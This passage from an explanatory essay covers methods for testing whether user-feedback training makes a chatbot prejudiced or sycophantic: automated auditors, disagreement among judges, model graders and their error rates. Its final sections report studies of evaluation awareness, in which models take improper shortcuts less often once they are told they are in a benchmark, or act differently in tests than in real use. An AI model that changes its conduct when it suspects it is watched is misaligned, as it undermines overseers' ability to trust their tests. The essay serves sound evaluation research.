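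A company could find a similar direction for blaming groups. It would need to check this direction on careful answers about immigrants and on scapegoating answers about the rich, to confirm that it didn't simply represent the topic of immigration. The method might find traits spread thinly across a dataset, which a search for openly prejudiced answers would miss. However, it can only predict what training might do, so the company would still have to test the trained chatbot.

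Automated auditors search more widely. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and tries to elicit bad behavior from another over many turns, and a third scores the conversation. An auditor could play the packer, complain about immigrants for ten messages and then ask who is to blame. This is a good way to discover that a chatbot can produce a prejudiced explanation. It is less useful for estimating how often ordinary users receive one, since the auditor may push harder than they would. The auditor's instructions also matter, because an auditor told to look for racism might never test for contempt for landlords.

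### Who decides what counts

All of these methods depend on someone judging the answers, and even experts disagree about which behaviors are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, while that of the average of all 106 was 0.96. By the usual formula for combining raters, a panel of 5 would reach about 0.53 and a panel of 20 about 0.82. A company that relied on two or three judges could therefore get quite different results from another company.

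The experts rated selective or slanted support for a user's opinion about as sycophantic as open agreement. This is encouraging for a test that includes misleading selections of true facts, but the experts read plain descriptions of the behavior, where it is easier to recognize than in a fluent answer.

Different definitions of sycophancy can also reverse the results. Ye and colleagues point out that a Gemini model was the most sycophantic in SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute a fact, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which covers personal advice. A chatbot could likewise do well on a test of open accusations and badly on a test of insinuations. Of the experts, 88.7 percent agreed that learning from human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. A controlled comparison of the same model trained with and without user feedback would be much stronger evidence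 than this informed opinion.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. To address this, the company could ask members of the blamed groups, and people with different politics, how they read the answers. The researchers also warn that tests in which users describe themselves can confuse sycophancy with legitimate personalization. Keeping the facts of the packer's case constant helps distinguish the two.

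It could also hide the group's name from the judges. If they read only that "members of Group A" had undercut everyone and cared about nobody, they would find it harder to excuse contempt for the rich while condemning contempt for immigrants, or the reverse. Some answers would still reveal the group, and judges would need its name to assess claims about evidence. One panel could therefore judge hostility without the name, while another checked the facts with it.

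Language models are cheaper judges than people and often more consistent. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of judgments about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85 percent. But models that learned from similar text may agree because they overlook the same prejudices.

Errors by even a fairly good judge make a small change in the average much harder to detect. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of prejudiced answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. When the true rate is 2 percent, more than half of the answers it flags will not actually be prejudiced. To detect a rise in the overall rate from 2 to 2.4 percent, the company would then need about 58,000 answers from each version instead of 21,000. Among the affected users, the number needed would rise only from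 40 to about 60. The company should measure these errors by giving the judge answers that people have already checked, with equal numbers of accusations against each group.

### Models that suspect a test

A chatbot may also behave differently if it recognizes it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release, calls this a key issue in testing whether models behave as intended. Monitoring a model after release may not make up for a misleading test, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

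A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's automated audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

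The available experiments gave conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

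Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

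Both studies concern agents carrying out tasks, but a chatbot could similarly guess that the packer's message was a test. It might answer more carefully than usual if it took the message for a test of racism, or agree with her more readily if it took it for a test of empathy. The company would then be measuring the effect of that guess as well as the chatbot's response to her.

The control helps here because suspicion of being tested won't create a difference between the two tuned versions if it affects both equally. It could still hide a difference if both versions gave careful answers only during the test. Training on user feedback might also make a chatbot more or less likely to suspect a test, so the company should record how often each version mentions that it might be in one.

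More realistic tests would reduce the problem. AISI built a more lifelike setting for Petri, in which the model works as a coding agent inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often. For the packer, the equivalent might be a conversation in which she asks for help with her résumé and mentions immigrants only when she explains why she left her last job. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem further. In OpenAI's trial of this method, the new models suspected a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.
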